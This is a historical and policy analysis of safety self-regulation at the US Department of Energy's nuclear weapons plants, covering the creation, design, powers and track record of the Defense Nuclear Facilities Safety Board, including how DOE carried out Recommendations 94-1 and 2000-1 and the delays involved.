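After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, Secretary of Energy John Herrington asked the National Academy of Sciences and the National Academy of Engineering what the accident meant for 11 of DOE's larger reactors. Their research arm, the National Research Council, formed a committee of 16 experts, which started work that August. Its first study covered Hanford's N-reactor and the K, L and P reactors at Savannah River. The members read DOE's orders, safety analyses, incident reports, audits and correspondence, and visited the sites.

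The committee published its findings in October 1987. It concluded that the reactors did not have the instability that Chernobyl's had. But they suffered from "acute aging", and DOE did not understand well enough how they would behave in severe accidents that civilian plants were designed to withstand, such as a loss of coolant. It was also unclear whether their filters could contain the radioactive material from a major accident. The committee also suspected that corrosion had caused cracks at Savannah River.

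The committee said DOE relied on contractors partly because they had more technical skill and experience than its own staff. It also criticized DOE for directing and monitoring the contractors too little. It recommended a group of outside experts to advise the energy secretary, with most of the group's work open to the public.

GAO had been describing similar problems for years, issuing 21 reports on safety, health and the environment at DOE's nuclear sites between January 1979 and November 1986, many at Glenn's request. Peach listed them for Glenn's committee in March 1987. They ranged from injuries at uranium enrichment plants to the cost of dismantling old reactors, but GAO repeatedly identified a weakness in having the same contractor meet both production targets and safety standards. Under this arrangement, GAO wrote in 1981, safety "must often compete with program goals". Two years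 later, GAO's *DOE's safety and health oversight program at nuclear facilities could be strengthened* found that DOE had made individual improvements without addressing this conflict.

DOE accepted some of the advice slowly. In 1981 it rejected GAO's proposal for a stronger internal safety office, then created one in 1985 after a review ordered by Herrington called the department's safety work "a disgrace". GAO's 1986 report on eight facilities found that some safety analyses still lacked DOE's approval and that assumptions about serious accidents differed between analyses. DOE told GAO (1986) that every existing high-hazard facility would have an approved analysis by September 1987. However, DOE approved the analyses itself and continued to refuse regular outside review, which it said "would not provide any additional assurances" of safety.

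Peach found this refusal hard to understand because DOE had turned to outsiders before when it was worried. In 1986 it asked six experts to examine the N-reactor. Two suggested closing it, and the other four wanted faster safety upgrades. DOE shut the reactor in January 1987 for $50 million in improvements.

### Six causes

The weapons plants put production first. According to Peach, DOE's own documents recorded that managers at Fernald put production ahead of workers' safety and health. Dissent's *Nuclear Civil War* reports that Joe LaGrone, who ran DOE's Oak Ridge office, acknowledged that the system put production over everything. GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1994) notes that other DOE officials conceded the same. These admissions are strong evidence because the officials had good reason to deny the charge.

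The safety rules did not bind the people who ran the plants. In 1986 GAO found contaminated groundwater at eight of nine sites, often at hundreds to thousands of times the drinking water standard. Four of the nine were not fully complying with the Clean Water Act. Some of the pollution was deliberate. Ohio's attorney general told Congress that for ten years from 1974, DOE had a policy at one uranium plant of spreading contaminated waste oil on the ground and tilling it into the soil, about 50,000 gallons in all. Witnesses also described widespread violations of radiation rules, as well as recommendations not to tell workers when they had exceeded the exposure limits.

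Contractors knew more than their overseers did. Besides its list of reactor accidents, Du Pont had found more leukemia than expected among Savannah River workers. DOE heard about this from a Centers for Disease Control panel, which had learned of the findings in 1983. An overseer that depends on the operator for information cannot easily tell when some is missing. Missing information does not explain Fernald, where the contractor passed on warnings and the government told it to carry on.

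Secrecy hid problems from people who might have forced the plants to fix them. The government withheld the 1966 Trumble report, which called for major safety reforms, from the public for 21 years. In 1989, a Senate committee found that the AEC had known between 1947 and 1954 that workers at several sites, especially Hanford, were receiving dangerous amounts of radiation. DOE also controlled nearly all research on the health effects of radiation, and its fear of lawsuits hindered that research. Employees could not discuss a process with colleagues who had no official need to know about it.

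Managers put off spending on safety both when a plant might close and when production goals rose, which saved money in that year's budget but increased later costs. In the 1970s DOE considered closing Fernald, so it did not invest in the plant and the equipment became obsolete. In the early 1980s DOE raised its production goals, and the worn-out plant had to produce more. By 1986 the N-reactor had been running for three years beyond its expected life.

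Outside reviewers could not make the AEC, or later DOE, act on their advice. In the late 1950s the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards called containment domes at the planned N-reactor "essential", but the reactor opened in 1963 without one. Other advisers had the same experience. GAO could publish its findings and receive a reply, but it could not make DOE accept outside review. At Y-12, by contrast, a newspaper editor obtained the mercury inventory because the Freedom of Information Act obliged the government to respond. Peach told the Senate that DOE lacked outside scrutiny "on a continuing basis".

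These causes reinforced one another. Secrecy made it easier to delay repairs, and a safety office without technical staff could not challenge a production manager who said a repair could wait. Removing only one cause would therefore have helped less than it might appear. The government released the Y-12 inventory in 1983, for example, but the Savannah River reactors ran above their safe power for another three years.

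### What the damage cost

In 1987 Peach estimated that making the sites he had reviewed comply with environmental law might cost over a billion dollars. GAO's *DOE's Management and Oversight of the Nuclear Weapons Complex* (1990) put the possible cost of dealing with contamination, waste and aging facilities across the whole complex at $155 billion. The second estimate covers much more work, but the government had also begun to examine its facilities more closely.

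Cleaning up Fernald cost about $4.5 billion, according to the Dayton Daily News' *Piketon*. At Y-12, DOE has run a system since 2005 that treats 300 gallons of contaminated water a minute, and it also planned a $125 million mercury treatment plant, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Weapons Complex Vol. 25 No. 30*. Cleanup at Y-12 was still under way in 2019. Hanford remains the most contaminated nuclear waste site in the Western Hemisphere, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026).

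People who lived near the plants received much less than the cleanup cost. In 1989 a judge approved a $78 million settlement for 14,000 neighbors of Fernald, an average of about $5,600 each. They had claimed $300 million for lower property values and emotional distress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). ELR's legal digest *Crawford v. National Lead Co* (1989) records that the court had ruled earlier that year that working for the government did not shield the operator from such claims, because the plant had broken environmental laws.

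DOE paid the settlement and would have had to reimburse National Lead for any damages the company paid. The contractor therefore had little financial reason to prevent the harm. Former Fernald workers can claim federal compensation without an individual estimate of their radiation dose if they worked there for a set period and have at least one of 22 listed cancers, according to the CDC's *Feed Materials Production Center*.

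### The comparison with civilian industry

Private companies also polluted heavily in these decades, so self-regulation may not deserve all the blame. This objection largely holds for Y-12's mercury. The plant released most of it in the 1950s and early 1960s, before Congress passed the main environmental laws, and a private factory on the same creek would have faced few limits. Chlorine makers also used large amounts of mercury, typically about 300 tons per plant by ChemRisk's figures. Congress created the Superfund cleanup program in 1980 mainly with private dumps in mind.

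Civilian nuclear power had its own long-standing hazards. James Riccio of the advocacy group Public Citizen, commenting on the findings of the Project on Government Oversight, concluded that the industry "cannot be trusted to regulate itself". His conclusion supports a stronger regulator and does not justify leaving the weapons plants without one.

The objection is much weaker for the 1970s and 1980s. By then, states and the EPA could enforce new pollution laws against private companies, but DOE claimed to be exempt from those laws until it lost in court in 1984. Private companies also hid pollution, but unlike DOE, they had no power to classify the evidence.

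Civilian and military oversight differed most clearly for reactors. A civilian reactor's license limited its power, and the NRC could order it to shut down if its emergency cooling was inadequate. At Savannah River, the Department of Energy made those decisions, and it also needed the tritium that the reactors produced. Self-regulation therefore did less to start the pollution than to let known hazards continue after civilian standards had changed.

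## How the outside safety board was designed

On April 26, 1986, a power surge destroyed a reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine, and fallout spread as far as Italy and Finland. Chernobyl made electricity, but the accident led Congress to examine American reactors that made weapons material as well as those that made power. Hanford's N-reactor was the only one that even superficially resembled Chernobyl's, because both had cores of flammable graphite. Analysts blamed the disaster partly on Soviet secrecy, but a House subcommittee found in 1986 that officials at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Department of Energy had told their own safety experts not to discuss the accident with the press, according to Offenhauer. The NRC also wanted the subcommittee to withhold details of 151 foreign accidents in 14 countries besides the Soviet Union.

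Meanwhile the arms race was slowing. President Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev discussed deep cuts in nuclear weapons at Reykjavik in October 1986, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty banning a class of missiles. Even Secretary of Energy John Herrington remarked, "We are awash in plutonium." It became harder to argue that weapons production was too urgent and too secret for outsiders to examine.

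Congress also got more evidence in early 1986, when DOE began releasing records on how weapons work had affected workers and nearby residents. Witnesses at hearings combined these records with GAO's reports. Democrats won control of the Senate that November, which made John Glenn chairman of the Governmental Affairs Committee. Glenn had been requesting GAO studies of the plants since 1980, and the Fernald plant was in his state.

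Press coverage probably mattered less than its volume suggests. The New York Times ran 85 articles on the plants in the last three months of Reagan's presidency, 39 of them on the front page, but Reagan had already signed the law creating the Safety Board.

### The Secretary's own committee

Herrington first tried a weaker arrangement. In 1987, on the National Research Council's advice, he created an Advisory Committee on Nuclear Facility Safety. He chose its part-time members (12 by GAO's count, 15 by Offenhauer's), mostly from outside DOE. It became known as the Ahearne committee after its chairman, John Ahearne, who had chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The committee took on serious problems, including Hanford's high-level waste, unsafe plutonium residues at Rocky Flats and poor training in radiation protection.

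In June 1987, GAO's Peach told Congress that an outside reviewer should be independent of DOE, have technical expertise, be able to review facilities as needed, have clear authority to make DOE address its findings, and give the public access to them. In July 1988, GAO reported that the Ahearne committee did not meet the criteria for independence and authority. The Secretary appointed its members, DOE paid for its work, and the committee had to coordinate any new inquiry with the Secretary before starting. Its charter made it "solely advisory", so the Secretary could ignore a recommendation without giving a reason. GAO also could not tell from the charter whether the committee would publish its findings.

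Herrington's successor, James Watkins, later asked the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Facility Safety to review the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground waste repository in New Mexico, and the committee addressed its report to him. No law protected the committee, and Watkins closed it in 1991 once the Safety Board was fully operating.

### Three models for an outside reviewer

The bills before Congress in 1987 differed over who should review the plants and how much power the reviewer should have. H.R. 783 would have put the weapons complex under the NRC, an existing regulator with staff, rules and experience. Environmental advocates, including Dan Reicher of the Natural Resources Defense Council and Glenn's aide Alvarez, liked this plan.

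The NRC did not want the job. It told Congress that it lacked the resources and that DOE's production plants differed technically from commercial reactors. It had also never dealt with weapons production and was not equipped for some of the security issues. More money and staff could have met these practical objections, but an NRC spokesman also raised one of principle, saying the commission valued "the clear distinction between military and civilian uses of atomic energy".

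H.R. 2047, from Representative Norman Dicks of Washington, where Hanford is located, proposed a new agency run by a single administrator, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's approval. The administrator could set standards for radioactive emissions and suspend a plant's operation or construction if the plant did not reasonably protect public health and safety. Every three months, the administrator would report to Congress on whether DOE was meeting the standards.

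Glenn's bill, S. 1085, proposed a board of three experts, no more than two from the same party. The board would investigate accidents, review DOE's standards and recommend changes, but Glenn stressed that it could not shut anything down. Under the bill's strongest provision, as critics on the Armed Services Committee read it, a Secretary who rejected certain recommendations would have to persuade the president to agree.

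Supporters of stronger powers pointed out that the AEC and DOE had ignored earlier advisers' warnings about reactor containment and other hazards. They feared that Congress would create another "toothless tiger". DOE replied that the earlier panels had lacked public attention and a legal right to an answer. Congress had never tried an advisory body with both, so those panels' failures were good evidence against the Ahearne committee but weaker evidence against Glenn's board.

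### The case against binding orders

In June 1987 DOE endorsed independent outside oversight in principle, as GAO later testified. So when the Senate Armed Services Committee took up Glenn's bill that autumn, the dispute was mainly about how much power the board should have. DOE and the Pentagon wanted a board credible enough to calm the public, partly because they needed Congress to pay for modernizing the plants, but they did not want it to be able to overrule the Secretary of Energy.

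Their most forceful argument was that a long shutdown of the tritium reactors at Savannah River would mean "unilaterally disarming". The surplus of plutonium did not weaken this argument, because tritium decays far sooner than plutonium, which lasts for thousands of years.

This was a serious objection to Dicks's administrator, who could have stopped the reactors, but not to a board that could only advise. Arms reductions later let the government recover tritium from retired weapons, which removed the immediate need to make more, but defense officials could not have counted on that in 1987.

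DOE also had to decide whether to spend its money on repairing old plants or save it for new ones. The Armed Services Committee wanted the Secretary to make that choice, because the Secretary was responsible for both production and safety. A reviewer who insisted on every possible repair might use up the money on buildings that DOE would soon replace.

The committee also thought Glenn's wording was too broad because it could give a small leak the same standing as a Chernobyl-scale accident, and opponents of nuclear weapons might sue to make the board pursue every minor risk. The committee instead used a standard from civilian nuclear law, "adequate protection" of public health and safety, which requires reasonable assurance of safety but does not require removing all risk. The board would also have to consider whether its proposals were technically and economically feasible.

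The committee also argued that DOE's environmental record made its safety record look worse than it was. Like DOE before it, the committee cited the contractors' low injury rates. It said the board should concentrate on accidents and unintended releases because the EPA and the states already regulated pollution at the plants. In the final law, Congress gave the board authority over DOE's waste storage facilities, including the Hanford tanks, but left most environmental cleanup to other agencies.

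Glenn and DOE disagreed most sharply about publicity. Under Secretary Joseph Salgado argued that public scrutiny would force a Secretary to take the board's advice seriously. Glenn answered that much of what DOE and the board needed to discuss was classified and would never reach the public, so he wanted some refusals of that advice to go to the president. His critics thought this would draw the president into minor disputes and make the board and DOE adversaries when they needed to solve technical problems together. Congress compromised by giving the president the decision only when a danger was imminent or severe.

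The Safety Board later defended the choice of advice over regulation. Its *Report to Congress on the Role of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (1998) argued that regulation often causes delay, and that delay in the weapons program could make others doubt the American nuclear deterrent. The board had an interest in the outcome, since DOE's leaders had recently favored having the NRC replace it over ten years. Ahearne, who had led both the NRC and the Secretary's committee, had taken the opposite position in 1994, when he told a House subcommittee that the NRC should regulate the defense plants.

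Congress put the compromise into the annual defense authorization act, which Reagan signed on September 29, 1988. The new board had five members instead of the three Glenn had proposed. GAO noted that the law included many of the features it had recommended. To reassure Glenn and others who thought the board's powers were too weak, Congress required the board to report after five years on whether it needed stronger ones.

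### Who sits on the board

The law is now in the U.S. Code under the title *The Public Health and Welfare*, and Congress has amended it several times. A passage added in 2013 describes the Secretary of Energy as the "operator and regulator" of the defense nuclear facilities and says the board's mission is to advise the Secretary in both roles. The law thus preserves self-regulation and adds an outside reviewer.

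The president appoints the five members with the Senate's consent. They must be civilians and respected experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may belong to the same party. No member may work for DOE or have a significant financial relationship with it or its contractors. This rule is strict in a field where many experts have worked for the plants, so the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose.

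Members serve five-year terms, which Congress staggered so that one would end each year. A member may serve a second term only if the Senate confirmed them more than two years after their first term began, and nobody may serve a third. The Secretary has no part in choosing the members and cannot dismiss them. The president picks one of the members as chairperson to run the agency, but each member has one vote and full access to the board's information.

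The board depends on the president to replace members on time. If a seat is still empty 180 days after a term ends, the president must either nominate someone or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The president must then explain again at least every 90 days, but the law does not force a nomination. Until December 2020, members whose terms had ended could stay until their successors arrived. Now they must leave when their terms end unless that would leave the board without a quorum, the minimum number of members it needs to act formally.

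The board needs three members for a quorum. Since 2022, the chairperson has been able to keep it working without a quorum for up to a year. Before making a recommendation or opening an investigation under this exception, the chairperson must notify Congress, wait 30 days and get another member's agreement. On a plain reading, a board with only one member cannot use the exception. These rules became important later, when the board had vacancies.

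### What the board can inspect and demand

The board reviews DOE's safety standards and how the plants apply them. It can investigate any event or practice it thinks has harmed or might harm public health and safety. It also reviews the design of each new defense nuclear facility before construction and checks the work as it proceeds. However, nothing the board does or fails to do in these reviews may delay construction, so it cannot use a slow review as an unofficial veto.

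The board has no authority over some hazards. Since 1991 the law has excluded the safety of nuclear weapons themselves, although the board can obtain the information about them that it needs to judge a plant. It can examine the building where technicians take a warhead apart, but judging whether the warhead's own safety devices work is not part of its job. The law also excludes the navy's reactors and the transport of nuclear weapons.

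The board has stronger powers to obtain information. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Board Enabling Legislation*, an older copy of the statute, gave it "ready access" to facilities, people and records. In 2019 Congress changed this to "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category DOE has assigned to a facility. *Responsibilities of Secretary of Energy*, a section of the U.S. Code, now allows the Secretary to refuse information only to a person who lacks the right security clearance or does not need the information for the job. If the board has asked in writing, the Secretary must refuse in writing, and both the board and the Secretary must report such refusals to Congress twice a year.

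A contractor's duty to cooperate is narrower, extending only as far as its contract provides or the company agrees. Under the same title of the U.S. Code, the board can also hold hearings, take testimony under oath and subpoena witnesses and documents anywhere in the United States. If someone disobeys a subpoena, the board can ask a federal court to order compliance, and the court can punish further refusal as contempt.

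The board can also station its own staff at a plant as resident inspectors, who can watch daily work. A visiting team sees a plant for only a few days, usually after managers have had time to prepare. The board may employ the equivalent of up to 130 full-time staff; the limit was 100 in 1988 and 150 from 1991 until 2015. It can also hire consultants, commission studies from the National Research Council and use the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's experts with that agency's consent.

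One of the board's powers binds the Secretary directly. It can require the Secretary to report on a subject, even if the report contains classified information. For example, the board could order DOE to report every month on the gas in a waste tank, but not to ventilate the tank.

The board must keep protected information secret. It may discuss official business in private if nobody votes and its lawyer is present, but it must publish a summary within two business days. These rules partly address the argument that secrecy justifies self-regulation.

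### A formal recommendation from draft to completion

The board's main tool is the formal recommendation. If the board finds that an earthquake could disable the fire sprinklers in a building that holds plutonium, for example, it first sends the Secretary a draft recommendation with its findings, data and analysis, at least 30 days before the final version. The Secretary has 30 days to comment, and the board may allow more time. Congress added this draft stage in 2013, and as of August 2026, *Board recommendations*, the section of the U.S. Code on the procedure, listed no later amendment.

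The draft stage lets DOE correct factual mistakes before the board takes a public position. It also lets DOE press privately for softer wording. The law limits that advantage by requiring the board to promptly publish its final recommendation, along with any related correspondence from the Secretary, in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices. The public then has 30 days to comment.

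The Secretary must answer a recommendation in writing within 45 days of its publication, though the board can extend this by up to another 45 days. The answer must state whether the Secretary accepts or rejects each part, what the Secretary thinks of the recommendation, and what DOE will do. DOE publishes the answer too, and the public has another 30 days to comment. The board may hold a hearing on any disagreement.

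If the Secretary accepts, DOE has 90 days from publication of the final decision to send the board an implementation plan. It can take another 45 days if it explains why to the board and six committees of Congress. For the sprinklers, the plan might cover an engineering study, new pipe supports and a test. DOE may start the repairs before the plan is ready.

DOE then has one year to finish the work. If it needs longer, the Secretary must tell the committees why and give a completion date. The law sets no final deadline and no penalty for finishing late.

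If everyone uses the full time allowed and nobody asks for an extension, a draft that reaches the Secretary on January 1 becomes final at the end of January. The Secretary answers by mid-March, the plan follows by mid-June, and DOE finishes by mid-June of the next year, about seventeen and a half months after the draft arrived. Extensions for the Secretary's answer and the plan could add three months, and delays in the repairs could add more. That is slow for a hazard that changes from week to week, though it may be reasonable for rebuilding a sprinkler system.

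### Refusal and imminent danger

If the Secretary rejects all or part of a recommendation, the board must either reaffirm it or revise it. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision. DOE must publish the decision and the reasons for it, and the Secretary sends both to the six committees. The board has no further step to take. Congress can hold a hearing, change the budget or pass a law, but it does not have to act.

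After accepting a recommendation, a Secretary can also decide that it is impracticable because of its cost, or that carrying it out would affect DOE's ability to meet that year's nuclear weapons requirements. In either case the Secretary must report to the president and the committees. The old conflict between production and safety stays inside DOE, but the Secretary has to disclose when production or cost took priority over safety.

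Secrecy weakens the procedure less than Glenn feared. Classified material stays out of the Federal Register, so the public may never learn of some disputes. But the exception covers only publication, and the Secretary must still send Congress the reasons for refusing a classified recommendation.

For an imminent or severe threat, the board skips the draft and public comment. It sends its recommendation to the Secretary of Energy and the president at the same time, with a copy to the Secretary of Defense. The Secretary of Energy advises the president, who decides whether to accept it. Once the president has received the recommendation, the board must promptly send it to Congress and, unless it is classified, publish it. The president must promptly tell the congressional committees the decision and the reasons for it.

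The Armed Services Committee's example of such a threat was the Savannah River reactors, which had run at more power than their emergency cooling could handle. Under this procedure, the board could have reported the danger to the president immediately, but it could not have ordered the operators to reduce power while it waited for the president's decision, for which the law sets no deadline.

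## What the safety board changed and what it did not

The Safety Board (DNFSB in official documents) began work in 1989 and issued seven sets of formal recommendations in its first year. The best test of its advice is Recommendation 94-1, issued in 1994, which covered unstable plutonium and other nuclear materials. DOE accepted it, promised a completion date for nearly every item, and later reported when it had finished, so its promises can be compared with the results.

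### The materials left in the pipeline

When the weapons plants were busy, workers stored plutonium scrap only briefly before recycling it into new weapons. When production stopped in the late 1980s, managers expected it to restart soon, so they left the plutonium in tanks, pipes, plastic bottles and hastily packed cans. Davis Hurt, an expert on the board's staff quoted by Offenhauer, put the amount at about 20,000 kilograms.

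Used reactor fuel also stayed where it was. It normally spent a short time under water before processing, but it sat there for years and corroded. In 1990 DOE had begun closing PUREX, the Hanford plant that could have processed the fuel. Hundreds of tons remained in Hanford's K-East Basin, a leaking pool a few hundred yards from the Columbia River.

Plutonium that touches plastic can produce hydrogen and compounds that catch fire in air. Plutonium solutions can leak, and if enough collects in one place, it can start a nuclear chain reaction. Such a "criticality accident" gives off a burst of radiation that would probably kill someone nearby. Hurt described an operator at Rocky Flats who filled bottles with solution in the dangerous range and stood them side by side. The bottles happened to hold too little solution for a reaction. In another case, a drum of plutonium waste exploded and contaminated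 two workers.

DNFSB's *Recommendation 94-1 to the Secretary of Energy* (May 1994) warned that imminent hazards could arise within two to three years. The board was especially worried about old tanks at Savannah River that held tens of thousands of gallons of radioactive solutions. If an earthquake broke them, the building would be practically impossible to clean. The board asked DOE for a single plan for all its sites. It wanted DOE to make the listed materials safe within two to three years and to put all plutonium metal and oxide into containers that met a new storage standard within about eight years. It also asked DOE to keep its old processing buildings usable, which DOE had failed to do with PUREX.

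That August, Secretary of Energy Hazel O'Leary accepted the recommendation. The Department of Energy's *DNFSB Recommendation 94-1 Implementation Plan* (1995) covered more materials than the board had listed and gave a completion date for each type at each site. The department warned that the dates depended on environmental studies it had not finished. It also noted that a slower schedule might sometimes be better, because repackaging plutonium exposes workers to radiation.

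### The dates promised and met

DOE made good progress on the most dangerous materials. By January 2000 most sites had repackaged the plutonium that was touching plastic. Workers had vented many drums to stop gas from building up, and Savannah River had turned about 300,000 liters of plutonium solution into metal. But in a follow-up, Recommendation 2000-1, DNFSB (2000) reported that DOE would miss most of the remaining milestones.

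DOE usually cited a shortage of money. The law requires it to send the president and Congress a report in such situations, but it had not done so in one of the board's most important cases. The board could only complain, writing that it did not understand why DOE had not sent the report.

The board then ranked the unfinished work by danger. Its first priority was the enriched uranium solution in outdoor tanks at Savannah River, where freezing or evaporation could leave a sediment capable of a chain reaction. DOE accepted the new recommendation and revised its plan. In July, the board approved the plan for most sites but found it lacking for Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico and for some materials at Savannah River (DNFSB, 2000).

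The table compares the Department of Energy's 1995 promises with the dates of its letters reporting that the work was complete. The source is *Rec. 2000-1 Prioritization for Stabilizing Nuclear Materials*, a department index of its correspondence with the board.

| Task | Promised in 1995 | Reported complete | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repackage plutonium metal and oxide, Rocky Flats | May 2002 | July 2003 (except classified metal) | 1 year 2 months |
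| Repackage plutonium oxide, Hanford | May 2002 | May 2004 | 2 years |
| Repackage plutonium, Savannah River | May 2002 | June 2005 | 3 years 1 month |
| Stabilize neptunium solution, Savannah River | December 2002 | October 2006 | 3 years 10 months |
| Remove fuel from the K-Basins, Hanford | December 1999 | October 2004 | 4 years 10 months |
| Deal with enriched uranium solution, Savannah River | December 1997 | August 2005 | 7 years 8 months |
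| Remove sludge from the K-Basins, Hanford | December 1999 | Unfinished in December 2013 | More than 14 years |

The uranium solution that the board ranked first in 2000 was among the last items DOE finished, although DOE had moved it to a double-walled tank by August 2001. DOE also revised its deadlines, so it could meet a new deadline and still be years late by the original one. In October 2006, it reported that it had put the K-East Basin's sludge into containers five days before the revised deadline, but in 1995 it had promised to have all the sludge out by the end of 1999.

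In 2008 the board closed Recommendation 94-1 because its successor, Recommendation 2000-1, covered the remaining work. Six milestones were still open, five of them at Los Alamos, according to a letter from the chairman, Eggenberger (2008). A later chairman, Winokur (2013), closed Recommendation 2000-1 more than nineteen years after the original warning, when DOE had completed 47 of its 50 commitments.

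Some of what remained was minor. The NNSA (National Nuclear Security Administration), the part of DOE that runs weapons work, had told the board that the last 2% of one group of Los Alamos materials did not need immediate treatment. The Hanford sludge was a larger problem. By then a legally binding consent order also required DOE to remove it, so DOE was no longer acting on advice alone.

### Restarting a reactor and a plutonium laboratory

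The board's first recommendation, in February 1990, was about the reactor operators at Savannah River. DOE planned to restart three reactors there, and later only the K-reactor. The board found that DOE had not properly specified what operators needed to know. It advised DOE to compare its requirements with those of the NRC, test every operator and supervisor, and retrain them. Board members, staff and consultants then spent more than 300 hours watching the crews at work and in a simulator. Board member Herbert Kouts recalled that plant staff had at first asked, "Why are you people bothering us?" Later, he said, they became enthusiastic about the changes.

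In December 1991 DOE announced that the K-reactor would restart at 30% of its historical full power. Six days later the board agreed that this level was safe enough but advised against going much higher without better evidence that the emergency cooling would work. This caution was a clear improvement on the site's practice in the 1980s, though DOE had chosen the 30% level before the board advised it. The K-reactor ran briefly in 1992 and never operated again.

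DOE revealed in 1990 that about 62 pounds of plutonium had collected in the ventilation ducts at Rocky Flats. A DOE official said a chain reaction was impossible with less than 400 grams, even under the most cautious assumptions. The ducts held about 70 times that amount, though it was spread through several buildings. On the board's advice, DOE began a cleanup program that included rehearsals in a mock-up and a separate procedure for each duct.

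The board also objected when DOE reviewed Building 559, a chemistry laboratory at Rocky Flats, for restart before fixing known safety problems. In September 1991 it advised DOE to finish the review only once those problems were solved or nearly solved. That December, Congress barred plutonium production facilities at Rocky Flats from resuming work until the board determined that the public was adequately protected, a power the board had nowhere else. DOE finished a second review of Building 559 in January 1992, the board found it adequate, and DOE authorized the laboratory to resume work. In this small case, a binding power did not cause the long delay that defense officials had feared in 1987.

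### Safety standards and Integrated Safety Management

DOE made much slower progress on its vague safety orders. In March 1990 the board asked DOE to identify which standards applied at its most important sites, judge whether they were good enough, and check whether the plants followed them. By May 1991 DOE had assessed only two of its orders, and the board called the work "quite superficial".

DOE did not produce an acceptable plan until November 1994. It was the fifth draft, and the board's technical director and general counsel had helped with it. Their help ended a long delay, but it also meant the board was judging a plan its own staff had worked on.

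The size of the job caused part of the delay. The Rocky Flats contractor had to search old files and interview retired employees to learn which standards its buildings had been designed to meet, and it found that records for buildings from before 1970 were weak. DOE was also turning its orders into formal rules that it could enforce with fines, and a single draft could draw 800 comments. The board also blamed DOE's culture, because managers relied on the judgment of individual experts and saw little need for written standards.

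In October 1995 the board issued a broader recommendation, 95-2, which led DOE to adopt a system called Integrated Safety Management. Until then, DOE had run separate programs to protect the public, workers and the environment. Under the new system, a crew first defines the job, then analyzes its hazards, sets up controls, works within them, and uses what it learns to improve the next job. A crew replacing a pump in a waste tank, for example, would plan for radiation, chemical vapors and falling equipment together.

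DOE put the system into practice partly through authorization agreements, in which a contractor committed to do specific work under specific conditions. These agreements were part of the contract and resembled the NRC's licenses. Contractors had often treated safety orders as goals to reach eventually, and the agreements addressed this weakness. By late 1999 DOE had more than 100 agreements in place.

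That number measures how widely DOE adopted the system but not how well it worked. In September 2004 the board warned that the system was failing to control work at Hanford's waste tanks. Controls there had failed in several incidents, and in one of them a worker received an excessive radiation dose. In 2009 the board's chairman still said that almost all safety shortcomings at the plants came from failing to apply Integrated Safety Management. His claim is hard to test, because investigators can find some fault in planning behind almost any accident.

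### What acceptance meant

DOE accepted every formal recommendation the board made in its first twenty years. This is a far better record than that of the AEC's advisers, whose warnings the agency could ignore without answering. But a Secretary could accept a recommendation while spending little at first and leave the expensive work to a successor. The board wrote in its 1995 report to Congress that it had no trouble getting DOE to accept its recommendations, and that its main problem was DOE's "subsequent inaction".

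The board sometimes closed a recommendation before the repairs were finished. Jacobson, in the trade publication ExchangeMonitor, describes one such recommendation on ventilation systems meant to contain radioactive material in an accident. DOE said it had done everything in its plan, but the Plutonium Facility at Los Alamos had not completed its upgrades. Other recommendations stayed open for a long time, including one on the safety culture at Hanford's waste treatment plant that the board took eight years to close (ExchangeMonitor, *DNFSB Closes Hanford Waste Treatment Plant Safety Recommendation*, 2019).

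DOE later resisted at least two recommendations. It rejected Recommendation 2019-2, which concerned the buildings at Savannah River that handle tritium for nuclear weapons. The board had warned that an accident there could cause radiation sickness or death in a significant number of people, according to a 2020 DOE notice. Savannah River Site Watch, a local watchdog group, called this the first rejection in the board's history (*In Troubling Move, DOE for First Time Rejects Safety Board Recommendation*, 2019).

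In December 2019 the board reaffirmed the recommendation and noted that the Department of Energy (DOE) "did not dispute our technical analysis" (DNFSB, 2019). DOE refused again in January 2020, arguing that work already under way gave adequate protection and that doing more would be "unnecessarily duplicative". The board had heard that argument before and was not persuaded, though DOE may have been right about the duplication. DOE both ran the buildings and decided whether to accept the recommendation.

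In February 2020 the board issued Recommendation 2020-1 on DOE's changes to its main nuclear safety rule. Among other things, the board wanted DOE to keep the existing definitions of facility hazard levels. DOE called its reply a partial acceptance, but it rejected eight of the 11 elements, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Energy Dept. Changes to Main Nuke Safety Management Reg in 'Draft Final'*. The Department of Energy (2020) argued that the changes would make its safety rules more effective and efficient without weakening protection.

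DOE finished the new rule before the dispute ended. Connery, the board's chair, then sent the new Secretary, Jennifer Granholm, a revised version of *Recommendation 2020-1 to the Secretary of Energy*, which she accepted in September 2021. The board welcomed the decision but observed that some of DOE's responses did "not fully embrace" its requests (DNFSB, 2021). DOE officially accepted the recommendation, but by then the board had changed its requests and DOE had already rewritten the rule.

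### Failures at Los Alamos and the waste repository

In June 2013 the director of Los Alamos paused most work at the Plutonium Facility because of weaknesses in its protection against criticality accidents. In February 2014 a drum of waste from Los Alamos burst at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground repository. A small amount of radioactive material reached the surface, and the repository did not resume disposal until 2017.

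The board had criticized Los Alamos and the other weapons laboratories for years. In 1995 it told the Senate that the laboratories had historically seen nuclear safety requirements as "undue restraints" and that their practices often fell short of commercial standards. In 2000 it found DOE's plan for the unstable materials at Los Alamos inadequate. In 2004 it issued a recommendation on DOE's oversight of complex and dangerous nuclear work. In these warnings the board addressed weak discipline and supervision but did not predict the particular failures of 2013 and 2014.

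The board was also slow to change its formal position. On May 1, 2014, less than three months after the drum burst, it closed a recommendation on federal safety oversight, although it had not fully verified one part of DOE's work. In the letter closing it, quoted by ExchangeMonitor (2014), Winokur cited "recent shortcomings in federal oversight" at both Los Alamos and the repository, and asked DOE for a briefing and a report within six months.

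### How much credit the board deserves

The end of the Cold War makes it hard to measure the board's effect. Many hazards would have shrunk without the board, because reactors that had shut down could not melt down and plants that had stopped making weapons had no production targets to put ahead of safety. But the sudden stop also created the problem of the stranded plutonium and fuel, so a simple comparison of the plants before and after 1989 could make the board look either better or worse than it was.

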